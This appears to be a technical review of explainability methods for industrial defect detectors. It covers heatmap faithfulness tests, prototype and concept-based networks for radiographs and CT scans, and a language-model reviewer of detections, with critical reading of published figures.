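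The auditors found fewer wrong detections with Grad-CAM than with LIME and gave it higher confidence scores. In Basha and Nambiar's conference slides, Grad-CAM's scores are 4 to 5 and LIME's are slightly lower. The paper does not state how many auditors took part, so the difference could reflect the preferences of two or three people. The auditors also compared the two kinds of heatmap with each other, not with a plain label, and their task did not include spotting the network's mistakes.

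Basha and Nambiar also measured Grad-CAM maps against expert outlines of the defects in 1,031 images. On average, the maps covered 77% of the outlined area. But this measure does not penalize a map for highlighting sound metal. A map that highlighted the whole image would score 100%, and one that highlighted a random 77% of the pixels would match Grad-CAM's score on average. The 77% figure would be much more informative alongside the share of the highlighted area that lay on defects.

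The questionnaire and the measurement both test plausibility, which is how well a heatmap agrees with what an expert would point to. An operator who wants to know why the network marked a region needs a faithful heatmap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions with a substantial influence on the output, and no others. A heatmap can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. If a network recognises cracked welds by a scratch on the plate, a faithful map would highlight the scratch and look wrong to an inspector, while a map that highlighted the crack would look right but be misleading about what the network had used.

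### Removing what the map marks

Deletion tests measure a heatmap's faithfulness by removing regions of the image, brightest in the heatmap first, and recording the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence drops early. Suppose it starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the image is removed. The area under this curve is 0.28. If the map had ranked unimportant regions highest, the confidence might have fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, with an area of 0.60. Insertion tests start with an empty image and restore the brightest regions first, so a faithful map makes the confidence rise early.

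*WeldVGG* applied a test of this kind, called ROAD, to two networks trained on RIAWELC, the study's own WeldVGG (56 million weights) and the standard MobileNetV3 (1.5 million). ROAD fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, which keeps the image fairly natural. The score is half the difference between the network's confidence without the map's darkest pixels and its confidence without the brightest. For example, confidences of 0.90 and 0.40 give a score of 0.25. A map unrelated to the network's output would score about zero.

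Over 2,443 test images, MobileNetV3 averaged 0.272 and WeldVGG 0.204. For porosity, MobileNetV3 reached 0.387, so removing the brightest pixels left its confidence 0.77 lower on average than removing the darkest. This is good evidence that the marked pixels matter to that network. The standard deviations, 0.192 and 0.198, are almost equal, and WeldVGG varies more relative to its lower average, so these figures give little support to the study's claim that WeldVGG's explanations are more consistent from image to image.

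The same study shows why a faithful heatmap is not evidence of a correct result. Both networks had an F1 score above 99.9% on RIAWELC, but their scores fell to about 64% when they were tested, without further training, on 120 images cut from the GDXray welds. WeldVGG's ROAD score rose slightly, from 0.204 to 0.228, so its heatmaps marked the pixels behind its outputs about as well as before, even though many more of those outputs were wrong.

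Deletion tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on what replaces the removed region. Poolpol and colleagues compared several heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The network was a transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should draw on the others (attention). They removed patches by setting them to extreme black values, setting them to the darkest value in the scan, or excluding them from the attention calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

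| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, the order given by the heatmaps did hardly better than a random one, because black patches are so unlike a real scan that they disturb the network wherever they lie. Excluding the patches from the attention calculation instead showed clear differences between the methods, even though most of the class-specific ones had marked the lesion in malignant cases and would have looked equally convincing to a radiologist. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM, although its developers designed it to be more faithful. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for a better network. Most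 X-ray detectors use convolutions, which have no attention calculation, so patches can't be excluded in this way. For these detectors, the most sensible way to remove a pore is probably to fill it with grey values from the surrounding metal, since the result resembles a sound weld.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found an even stronger dependence in industrial data, using maps that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. When they replaced deleted regions with zeros, Attention Rollout, a method that traces attention through the layers of a transformer, had a deletion area of 0.211, while Grad-CAM on three other networks had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the regions instead, the order reversed. They conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of network, heatmap method and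 way of removing regions, not of the heatmap method alone.

RISE, which was also tested, hides random parts of the image and gives more importance to regions whose presence goes with a high score. Its deletion area was about 0.1 for every network, better than that of any other method tested. Part of this advantage may arise because RISE and the deletion test both hide parts of the image. A supplier who claims that a detector's heatmaps are faithful should therefore state how the test removed regions, and ideally show that the result holds for more than one removal method.

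### Randomised weights

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about pores, so its map should look different. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image rather than the training. An edge filter uses no network weights, yet it outlines every pore and could be mistaken for an explanation. A related test trains the network on randomly shuffled labels and checks whether the map changes.

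Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues that found some heatmap methods insensitive to the network's weights or the training labels. They also cite a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels that the heatmaps marked as important from the training images and then retrained the network. Retraining avoids testing the network on images with patches unlike any it has seen. Several methods were little better than random selection at identifying important pixels.

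The weight-randomisation test can only rule a heatmap method out, because a map that changes with the weights may still mark the wrong regions. The test is particularly worth running in X-ray inspection because flaws, letters and steps in wall thickness all have visible edges, and a method that only responds to edges will often highlight the flaw.

### A small pore under a coarse map

Even a faithful heatmap may add little to a bounding box. For the GDXray test, *WeldVGG* cut the radiographs into segments 1 cm wide and scaled them to 224 pixels, so each cell of the heatmap's 28 by 28 grid covers 0.36 mm of weld. A pore 0.3 mm across fits inside a single cell. Enlarging the map to full size spreads the colour over about 0.7 mm, so a well-placed box locates the pore more precisely.

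The heatmap's grid is too coarse to show an operator whether the network reacted to a pore or to something near it. Based on WeldVGG's filter sizes and pooling steps, each value in the last grid depends on 68 by 68 pixels, or about 3 mm of weld in each direction, which is a much larger area than the cell covers. A lead letter 1 mm away from a pore could therefore contribute to the brightness of the cell over the pore. If the detector mistakes the hole in a letter for a pore, the heatmap highlights the hole just as it would a real pore.

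One network that Jia and colleagues tested has an even coarser final grid. It reduces a wafer map of 64 by 64 pixels to 2 by 2, so each Grad-CAM value covers a quarter of the image. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their channels respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges, which many kinds of defect share. Heatmaps add more to a classifier that labels the whole image without giving a location than to a detector.

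Heatmaps of three-dimensional data can be coarse in depth as well as in height and width. Vishwesh and Böttger (2026), in *XAI-Enabled Inspection Agent for Automated Defect Detection and Intelligent Reporting*, describe a demonstrator from the Fraunhofer Institute for Nondestructive Testing in Germany. It uses a three-dimensional network to find defects in volume data, with ultrasonic scans as the example, and an adapted Grad-CAM to compute a heatmap for the whole volume. An expert can open the heatmap in ParaView, a program for viewing scientific data, and filter it by depth. Vishwesh and Böttger say that the system "potentially enhances transparency, accuracy, and efficiency". If such a network shrank the data by a factor of eight in each direction, as WeldVGG does before its last layers, each heatmap cell would cover 512 volume elements, compared with 64 pixels in a flat image.

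### Blank maps

On welds without defects, WeldVGG's heatmaps were nearly empty, while those of MobileNetV3 showed faint colour across the image. *WeldVGG* takes the empty maps as a sign that its network better understands the absence of a defect. An operator might even take a blank map as confirmation that the part is sound.

A Grad-CAM map can be blank even when the network responds to a defect. In the 2 by 2 example, suppose that channel 2 responds to thin lines and the image contains only a crack, so channel 1 is zero everywhere. The weighted sums for "pore" are then 0, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.2. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so the map is blank although channel 2 responds clearly to the crack. A map for "crack" might highlight it, but the software usually shows only the map for the predicted class. A crack too faint to affect any channel would leave every map blank.

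Testers would have to compare the maps of sound welds with those of defective welds that the network had labelled as sound to find out whether a blank map is reassuring. RIAWELC offers almost no such cases. In WeldVGG's best run, the only error was a confusion between a crack and a lack of penetration, so no defective weld passed as sound. Even with a separate map for "defect", the plain check by Dong and colleagues overlooked nearly half of the missed defects.

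The colours can also mislead, because many programs stretch each map so that its highest value appears bright red. Two maps with peaks of 1.6 and 0.02 then look equally strong, and an image of a sound part can show a red patch where the response is close to zero. A fixed colour scale would avoid this, but it may make a weak response to a real flaw too pale to notice.

### Lighting, letters and edges

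Heatmaps are easier to justify as a tool for finding out that a network relies on the wrong features. Suppose a detector makes 100 false calls on a plant's radiographs, and in 60 of them the heatmap highlights lead letters or the edge of the imaging plate. No single map proves that the network relies on these features, but the pattern gives the developer a reason to investigate them.

Elion and colleagues give an industrial example, though with photographs instead of radiographs. They trained a network on a public collection of casting photographs, and it classified 98.7% of the 715 test images correctly, with nine errors. In one error, it labelled a sound casting as defective, and the heatmaps suggested that it had reacted to the lighting. An accuracy figure would not have revealed this. A plant could then correct the lamps or add photographs with similar lighting to the training set.

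Elion and colleagues say only that lighting seems to be the cause, and they did not test this by changing the light. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, likewise interpret heatmaps of castings and metal surfaces by linking them to visible defects. They do not develop numerical measures of explanation quality or study operator trust. Their finding that the networks respond to physically meaningful features therefore depends on how plausible the maps look.

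If the heatmap for a supposed pore with a score of 0.47 lies on a lead letter, a developer can test whether the letter caused the detection by painting over it with grey values from the surrounding metal and running the detector again. A fall to 0.05 would confirm that the letter was the cause, and a score of 0.45 would rule it out. Pasting the same letter onto radiographs of sound welds would then show how often it triggers a false call. It is harder to show that letters have no influence. Even when heatmaps lie on the flaws, a letter within the same 3 mm could contribute to the same bright cell. To rule that out, the developer would have to remove the letters from many radiographs and check that the scores stay the same.

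## Explaining a decision by comparison with known examples

A heatmap shows roughly where a network responded, but not what it responded to. A prototype network stores a few typical cases, called prototypes, and calculates its result from the similarity between a new image and each of them. The operator can see, for example, that the network marked a spot because it resembles a known pore. On CT scans of a material for aircraft engines, such a network was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, though it missed more defects. The comparison determines the result, but the similarity measure comes from a network that is as hard to understand as any other.

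### From a patch to a probability

*This Looks Like That* (2018) presented ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, and tested it on photographs of birds. One of its prototypes matched the heads of albatrosses, and another matched the yellow wing stripes of a warbler. The paper points out that examples that a network does not use in its calculation do not always explain its decisions faithfully.

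Peña Corredor and colleagues, from the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the manufacturer Safran Ceramics, adapted the idea to SiC/SiC, a composite of silicon carbide fibres in a silicon carbide matrix. Its defects are mainly pores, which usually stand out, and fainter line-like flaws. The group decided against segmentation, partly because experts disagreed about where the line-like flaws end. Their network labels patches of 64 by 64 pixels as defective or sound.

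The network is based on ResNet-50, a standard design with 50 layers. It turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding. The software rescales these numbers so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training patches. Each prototype $P_k$ is a list of the same length, and its distance from the patch's embedding $z$ is the average squared difference:

$D_k = \frac{1}{2048}\sum_{i=1}^{2048}(z_i - P_{k,i})^2$

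There are six prototypes, three for sound patches and three for defective ones. The network converts each distance to $e^{-D_k/\tau}$, which is larger for closer prototypes. The value $\tau$ starts at 1 and hardly matters for the principle. The network then adds up the values within each class, and the probability of a defect is the defect class's share of the total:

$p = \frac{\sum_{\text{defect}} e^{-D_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{-D_k/\tau}}$

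The table works through one patch with invented distances and $\tau$ = 1.

| Prototype | Class | Distance | $e^{-D_k}$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure air | Sound | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| Healthy matrix | Sound | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.08 |
| Matrix with air interface | Sound | 1.6 | 0.202 | 0.19 |
| Pores | Defect | 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.38 |
| Line-like defects | Defect | 2.1 | 0.122 | 0.11 |
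| Pores and lines | Defect | 1.4 | 0.247 | 0.23 |

The defect prototypes account for 0.776 of the total 1.078, so the probability of a defect is 0.72. Temperature scaling with the study's value of 0.608 raises it to 0.82, well above the threshold of 0.511. The operator would see the patch classified as defective and most similar to the pore prototype.

Because the network adds up the values within each class, the closest prototype does not always belong to the predicted class. Suppose another patch has a distance of 1.0 to the matrix with air interface, 4.0 to the other two sound prototypes, and 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 to the defect prototypes. The probability of a defect is 0.62 before temperature scaling, although the closest prototype is a sound one. A display that named only the closest prototype would contradict the network's prediction.

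### How experts chose the examples

For each of the six types, an expert picked six typical patches from the training set. The group first used the average of their embeddings as that type's starting prototype. But an average does not correspond to any real patch, so nobody can look at it, and it may lie in a region with few real examples. The group therefore switched to the patch whose embedding was closest to the average.

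Training then adjusts the prototypes and the last block of the network, moving each patch's embedding towards prototypes of its own class and away from those of the other class. Without a constraint, several prototypes can converge until they represent the same thing, which makes their names meaningless. The group added a penalty for moving prototypes away from the expert's examples, and found that this contributed most to keeping them distinct. They set the strength of all the penalties by trial and left a systematic test for later.

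After training, a prototype is again only a list of numbers, so the software shows what it represents by displaying the training patches closest to it. These are usually not the patches the expert chose. Most fit the intended type, but a few isolated pores appear among the examples of line-like defects.

### Part edges that looked like defects

The first design had only two prototypes for defect-free patches, one for pure air and one for defect-free matrix. Many defect-free patches fitted neither because they contain the edge of the part, where matrix meets air. The network had arranged patches mainly by contrast. Air and matrix are both fairly uniform, so the embeddings of plain matrix lay closer to those of air than to those of part edges. The two prototypes merged into one for uniform patches, and part edges were grouped with the defects.

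The group added a third sound prototype for matrix with an air interface. In an invented example, an edge patch has a distance of 0.3 to this prototype, 3.0 to healthy matrix, 3.5 to air, and 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8 to the defect prototypes. The probability of a defect is then 0.41. Without the edge prototype, the same distances would give 0.88.

The expert's examples of defects needed a similar correction. If most of them had contained an edge, the network could again have learned to associate edges with defects. For each type of defect, the expert therefore chose three patches with an edge and three without. The group gives no error counts for the first design, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some of the remaining errors lie in the region between part edges and defects.

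### Almost the same accuracy, but more misses

The group kept 418 of its 4,184 curated patches (10%) for testing. The table compares the prototype network with the ordinary ResNet-50 on these patches. Specificity is the share of sound patches that a network leaves unmarked.

| | Ordinary network | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| F1 score | 0.945 | 0.939 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.967 | 0.914 |
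| Precision | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| Specificity | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Defective patches missed | 5 of 152 | 13 of 152 |
| False calls | 12 of 266 | 5 of 266 |

The prototype network made only one more error in total, but it missed more than twice as many defective patches. The two are about equally well calibrated, at least for this mix of defective and sound patches.

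The difference in recall is probably real, although Peña Corredor and colleagues note that the two networks' confidence intervals overlap and consider their performance broadly similar. Both networks classified the same patches, so a stricter comparison can take into account which patches each one missed. Peña Corredor and colleagues do not report how many misses the networks shared. If the prototype network missed the same five patches as the ordinary one and eight more, a difference this large would arise by chance between two equally good networks only about 0.8% of the time. If the two networks missed entirely different patches, the figure would be about 10%.

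The group calls the lost recall a modest "interpretability tax" and finds it reasonable because an expert has to review every positive prediction anyway. This argument fits false calls better than misses, because an expert who reviews the marked patches can dismiss a false call but won't see a defect that the network left unmarked.

Whether fewer false calls make up for more misses depends on how common defects are. At the 2.7% rate in the raw data, for every 1,000 patches inspected, the prototype network would miss about 1.4 more defective ones than the ordinary network and make about 26 fewer false calls, if its error rates stayed the same. The ordinary network would then be the better choice if a miss cost more than 18 times as much as a false call. At a defect rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to cost 500 times as much for the ordinary network to be better. For comparison, under the costs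 that Di Francesco and colleagues assumed for welds, finding a crack saves about 136 times the price of reading a radiograph.

Much of the loss in recall may also come from the choice of threshold. The group set each network's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which gives misses and false calls equal weight. Across all thresholds, the two networks separate defective from sound patches about equally well (AUC 0.994 for the prototype network and 0.993 for the ordinary one). A lower threshold for the prototype network might therefore restore the recall but produce more false calls. Comparing the two networks' false calls at the same recall would show how much the prototypes reduce performance.

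These figures are also calculated per patch, not per defect. A network can miss one patch of a long flaw and still find the flaw, but a small pore may lie in a single patch. The group suggests smoothing the defect map with a majority vote over overlapping patches, but this could erase a faint flaw that the network marks in only one or two patches. Without flaw sizes, the results do not give a probability of detection (POD).

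### What a comparison explains

Prototypes have a clear advantage over heatmaps, which may be unfaithful, because the six distances determine the prototype network's probability exactly. If the pore prototype accounts for most of the total, it is the reason the probability is high.

The distances don't show why two patches are similar, because they are calculated from 2,048 numbers from a 50-layer network. Two patches can have similar embeddings because both contain a round cavity, or because both have the same noise or contrast. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that similarity in the embedding can differ from visible similarity, by misleading ProtoPNet's comparisons with specially made noise and JPEG compression artefacts. A different exposure or CT reconstruction might have a comparable effect on an X-ray defect detector, but this would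 need testing.

ProtoPNet's prototypes represent parts of an image. The prototypes for the composite represent whole patches, because the network averages its features over the patch before it computes any distance, so it can't show which spot within the patch resembled a pore. An explanation that does show the location can still be open to doubt. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised the way ProtoPNet displays its prototypes and proposed other methods for locating them.

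The named defect type is also less reliable than it looks. The training images were labelled only "defect" or "non-defect", and the types came from 18 expert examples of defects. The group does not report how often the named type was correct. Many acceptance rules treat line-like flaws differently from pores, so an inspector would need that figure before relying on the named type.

An unfamiliar flaw can get a confident score. If every distance in the first table were 10 units larger, all six values of $e^{-D_k}$ would shrink by the same factor and the probability would still be 0.72. The network would still report a pore, even though the patch resembled none of the prototypes. The system could send a patch to an operator whenever its smallest distance exceeds a limit, but this check would have the same weaknesses as other tests for unfamiliar images.

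Peña Corredor and colleagues mapped where the errors on ordinary patches occurred. They projected all the embeddings onto a plane and found two separate groups, one of low-contrast patches and one of high-contrast patches. Most errors lay in the high-contrast group, where part edges, pores and lines adjoin. No errors occurred among patches dominated by the prototypes for air or for mixed pores and lines. Such a map could help a plant decide which results to review. However, some errors lay near the healthy matrix prototype, in the group that the paper describes as unable to contain defects. These were probably missed defects, because a patch close to healthy matrix normally counts as sound.

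The map describes only the four laboratory specimens. The group split the data by patch and reported no test on a specimen kept out of training. Its results therefore do not show whether the prototypes would fit parts from another furnace or scanner.

### Whether people notice a wrong comparison

A prototype would help an operator most by exposing a mistake, for example by showing a pore beside a patch that contains only an edge. Peña Corredor and colleagues did not test this with inspectors, and results from other kinds of images are discouraging. *HIVE* (2021) tested explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations raised trust even when the prediction was wrong, and they did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell which were which.

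*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of that study because participants rated vague qualities on fine scales and did not see how strongly each prototype had contributed. The second objection matters here, because an inspector who sees shares of 0.38 for pores and 0.19 for an edge has more information than one who sees only two pictures. Yet *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to already trained networks, found a similar problem. Its participants were confident about correct predictions but had difficulty identifying incorrect ones.

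In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found ProtoPNet's explanations convincing for 89% of the masses the network labelled malignant, but sufficiently satisfying for only 50% of those it labelled benign. These are one person's ratings, but if inspectors responded the same way, prototypes would help them least with parts the network labels as sound, which is where they would have to look for missed defects.

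### Concepts in place of examples

A related approach uses named properties, called concepts, such as "hole" or "uneven tone". In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores each concept and then computes the result from these scores alone. Someone who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the result changes.

Suppose such a model classifies a spot on a radiograph as a pore. The concept "dark spot" has a value of 2.0 and a weight of 1.0, and "lettering" has a value of 0.2 and a weight of −1.5. The sum is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.85. The operator recognises the spot as the hole in a lead letter and marks "lettering" as present. If the software then sets the value of "lettering" to 3.0, the sum falls to −2.5 and the score to 0.08.

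*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind, CONVAD, for photographs of industrial products. When a user corrects a concept, the software replaces its value with a typically high or low one from the training data. In a user study with 582 responses, people rated CONVAD's explanations effective in 73.5% of cases and misleading in 3.1%. The figures were 60.7% and 11.7% for a competing system that explains its results with a multimodal language model. The ratings don't measure whether the explanations helped people find more defects.

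Labelling every training image with concepts takes a lot of work, so the group used a language model for this as well. Its labels agreed with manual ones 91.3% of the time on 400 images. This figure may overstate how good the labels are, because if only five of 40 concepts applied to an image, answering "no" to all 40 would be right 87.5% of the time. CONVAD also combines the concept score with a second score from a heatmap, so the list of concepts explains only part of the final result.

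Developers can also test an ordinary network for concepts without rebuilding it. The method, called TCAV, comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find out whether a detector confuses part edges with defects, a developer would collect patches with edges and a set of random patches, and record the network's internal values for both. A simple classifier then finds the direction $v$ in these values that best separates the two sets. For each defective image, the software checks whether a small step along $v$ would raise the defect score. If $g$ is the gradient of that score, the test is whether

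$g \cdot v > 0$

The TCAV score is the share of images for which a concept raises the model's score. A TCAV score of 0.9 for edges, well above the scores for randomly chosen concepts, would be a warning. But TCAV counts only the direction of the effect, so edges that raised the model's score slightly on every image would get the maximum TCAV score of 1.

The developer has to think of the concept first. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, automated this step for quality control, including the detection of pinholes in metal castings. Their software uses Grad-CAM to select influential square patches, groups similar ones into concepts, and tests each group with TCAV. An earlier method enlarged small patches to fill the network's input, which can make a harmless pinhole look like a large cavity. SPACE repeats the patch like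 a tile instead, so the hole keeps its size. An expert then judges from the groups whether the network relies on pinholes or on something irrelevant, such as the background.

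## Language models that review and explain detections

Operators who see a heatmap, a prototype or a list of concepts still have to put the reason for a detection into words. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, can write a reason for them, and developers also use these models to remove a detector's false calls. In a test on radiographs of castings, a language model removed about 30% of the false calls but also rejected some real defects, mainly small ones. The written reasons are harder to assess, because a fluent explanation may not give the real cause of a decision and may include details that nobody measured.

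### How InsightX Agent works

*INSIGHTX AGENT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector with a language model to inspect aluminium castings. The detector proposes many boxes at several scales, removes overlapping ones by non-maximum suppression and refines the rest. When an operator asks about defects, the language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, calls the detector and then reviews the boxes. It answers general questions about testing without calling the detector.

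Retraining all 7 billion weights would have taken well over 80 GB of graphics memory. The group instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$W = W_0 + BA$

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. At the group's rank of 8, $B$ has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, so only 64,000 weights need training.

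In training, the model first learned from 1,000 questions and answers about non-destructive testing, such as what porosity looks like in an aluminium casting. It then learned to imitate sample reports on about 100 radiographs. Two commercial language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, drafted these reports, and people combined and checked them. Each report states the detection, the visible evidence, an assessment and a recommendation.

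For the review, the model receives the radiograph twice, once plain and once with the boxes drawn on it. A prompt leads it through six steps:

1. It describes the image quality and the visible structure of the part.
2. It examines each box, judges how well the box fits, and can redraw a loose one.
3. It rejects a box that shows an imaging artefact, a normal structure, random noise, an edge effect or something physically implausible. One of these reasons is enough. If none applies but the evidence is weak, it marks the box as uncertain.
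4. It adjusts the confidence score.
5. It checks the results for consistency, completeness and plausibility.
6. It writes a report that sorts the boxes into confirmed, uncertain and rejected.

Each step builds on the ones before, so an early mistake can spread. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026) reports this in tests on photographs of building defects, where a wrong answer about the type of defect became part of the prompt for locating it. If the first step described a row of pores in a casting as part of the structure, the third step would be more likely to reject them. Liu and colleagues argue that removing any one step would break the chain, but they tested the review only as a whole, so their results do not show which steps help.

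### Thresholds made of words

The formulas for the review look like a calculation. A box counts as uncertain, for example, if the strength of its evidence is below a threshold $\tau_E$. The fourth step turns the detector's score $c$ into a new score:

$c' = c \cdot \omega_E \cdot \omega_C \cdot \omega_X$

The three factors stand for the strength of the evidence, its consistency and its fit with the context. But Liu and colleagues explain that the model does not compute these values in the ordinary sense. The model is prompted to rate the evidence as "strong", "moderate" or "weak" and to base its decision on that rating, so strong evidence leads to a confirmed defect and weak evidence may lead to an uncertain one. The formulas describe the intended reasoning, so a plant could not look up $\tau_E$ or adjust it until the miss rate fell below a chosen limit.

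Even taken literally, the formula can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, because it multiplies the score by three factors between 0 and 1. Three factors of 0.9 reduce a score of 0.47 to 0.34. With perfect evidence, all three factors are 1, and even a clear defect stays at 0.47.

This would suit an overconfident detector, but some networks are underconfident. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a network to classify defects in photographs of steel surfaces. It gave 223 of the 270 test images scores between 0.60 and 0.90, averaging 0.80, and classified all 223 correctly. A correction would have to raise these scores. Liu and colleagues call their fourth step "confidence recalibration", but they did not measure calibration before or after it.

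They also set the randomness of the text generation to zero, so the same image and boxes always produce the same report. This makes the review repeatable, which is useful for an audit, but not more accurate. A second radiograph of the same part, with slightly different noise, could still lead to a different verdict.

### Fewer false calls and more misses

Liu and colleagues trained the system on 571 casting images from the GDXray collection and tested it on 143 others. They split the images within each series, so the test set included parts that the detector had seen in training. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with a labelled box was at least 0.5. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

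| | Detector alone | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.68% ± 1.07 | 94.77% ± 0.98 |
| Recall | 98.94% ± 0.73 | 98.38% ± 0.79 |
| F1 score | 95.71% ± 0.66 | 96.54% ± 0.64 |

For every 1,000 real defects, the review therefore resulted in about 24 fewer false calls and about 6 more misses. The next table converts the results for each defect size in the same way. Small defects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, and large ones at least 96 by 96.

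| Per 1,000 defects | False calls, detector alone | False calls, with review | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 78 | 54 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Small | 98 | 90 | 14.9 | 29.2 |
| Medium | 70 | 43 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| Large | 56 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

For large defects, the review more than halved the false calls without rejecting any real defects. For small ones, it rejected 14 real defects and 8 false calls, and the miss rate rose from 1.49% to 2.92%. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to defects with low contrast or partly hidden behind other structures, which are also the defects an operator is most likely to overlook. A plant could limit these losses by letting the language model reject only larger boxes.

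Across all sizes, the review removed about four false calls for each additional miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about four times as much as a false call. In the weld example of Di Francesco and colleagues, a miss costs about 136 times as much, far above that limit.

The 0.83-point gain in F1 is also uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs is about 0.65 points. If the runs with and without review were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.53 points, and a gain this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Comparing the versions run by run might give a clearer result if both used the same trained detectors, but this can't be done from the published averages. YOLOX-s, an ordinary detector that the group tested for comparison, reached an F1 score of 95.76% without a language model.

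The detector takes less than a second per image, but the language model takes 45 to 60 seconds to review a typical image with three to five boxes. On one graphics processor, reviewing 1,000 such radiographs would take 12.5 to 17 hours. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable for batches and for valuable parts, and suggest using several processors or a smaller model where it is too slow.

### Comparing the review with a simple threshold

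A developer can also trade recall for precision by raising the detector's score threshold, which takes no extra time. Liu and colleagues compared the full system with the detector alone and with the language model alone, but not with the detector at a higher threshold. If a higher threshold also removed 24 false calls and missed 6 defects that the detector had found, the language model would not have improved accuracy.

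Part of the improvement may come from removing duplicate boxes. In two of the three cases that the group describes in detail, the detector had drawn two overlapping boxes around one flaw, and the language model rejected the one with the lower score. A duplicate counts as a false call in the evaluation, so removing it raises precision. A stricter overlap limit in non-maximum suppression might do the same in milliseconds. To find out how much the language model contributes, testers would have to count how many rejected boxes were duplicates and how many marked sound metal.

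*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) compares three methods on everyday photographs. A vision-language model had to find the object that a phrase described, but in 30% of cases the phrase belonged to another image and the correct response was to reject it. The system was right in 84.1% of cases when it used the model's yes-or-no answer, and in 87.7% when it used the probability the model assigned to "yes", with a threshold tuned on separate images. A verifier trained for the task reached 88.8%.

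A plain "yes" doesn't show whether the model gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%, which may explain the difference. On several public benchmarks with other kinds of missing objects, however, the plain answer did better than the trained verifier. For radiographs, a developer could record the model's probabilities for "strong", "moderate" and "weak" and tune a threshold on labelled flaws. This would also give the developer a score to calibrate.

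A reviewing model can also confirm claims too readily. *INSPECT* (2026), a study of images from assembly work, tested whether models could identify claims about the assembly that the image contradicted. A verifier trained for this task identified 11 of 20 such claims. Qwen3-VL, the successor to the model in InsightX Agent, identified none under either of two test procedures. Twenty cases is a small sample, but a reviewer with this tendency would confirm most of a detector's false calls.

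### Defects that never reach the review

The review in InsightX Agent sorts the detector's boxes into confirmed, uncertain and rejected, and has no category for a new box. If the detector proposes no box on a crack, the crack cannot appear in the report. The model can redraw a box, which might turn a slightly misplaced one into a correct detection, and the fifth step includes a check for completeness. But neither lets the model add a defect that the detector missed.

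Liu and colleagues describe one case as a prevented miss. The detector had given a faint spot a score of 0.472, and the language model marked it as uncertain and referred it to an expert. They point out that an ordinary system might have discarded the detection. But at a threshold of 0.4, the operator would have seen it even without the language model.

A review can recover defects in this way only if the detector sends it boxes with low scores. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 flaws with 10 false calls at a threshold of 0.4, and 98 flaws with 200 false calls at a threshold of 0.1. A reviewer that kept 99% of the real flaws and removed 95% of the false calls from the second set would leave 97 flaws and 10 false calls, which is better than using the 0.4 threshold alone. The review in InsightX Agent removed only about 30% of the false calls, which would leave 140 in this example. It might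 perform differently on boxes with very low scores, since some of them may be obvious noise.

Another option is to have the language model search the image for defects the detector missed. *Visual Language Model as a Judge for Object Detection in Industrial Diagrams* (2025) proposes a similar method for engineering drawings, in which a model checks the whole drawing and smaller areas for missed symbols. Those symbols have sharp black lines, so they are easier to see than a crack that barely exceeds the noise. When Liu and colleagues trained their language model to find casting defects without the detector, it had a recall of 7.86% and a precision of 1.18%. For every 1,000 defects, it would find about 79 and make roughly 6,600 false calls. Even among large defects, it found fewer than 10%.

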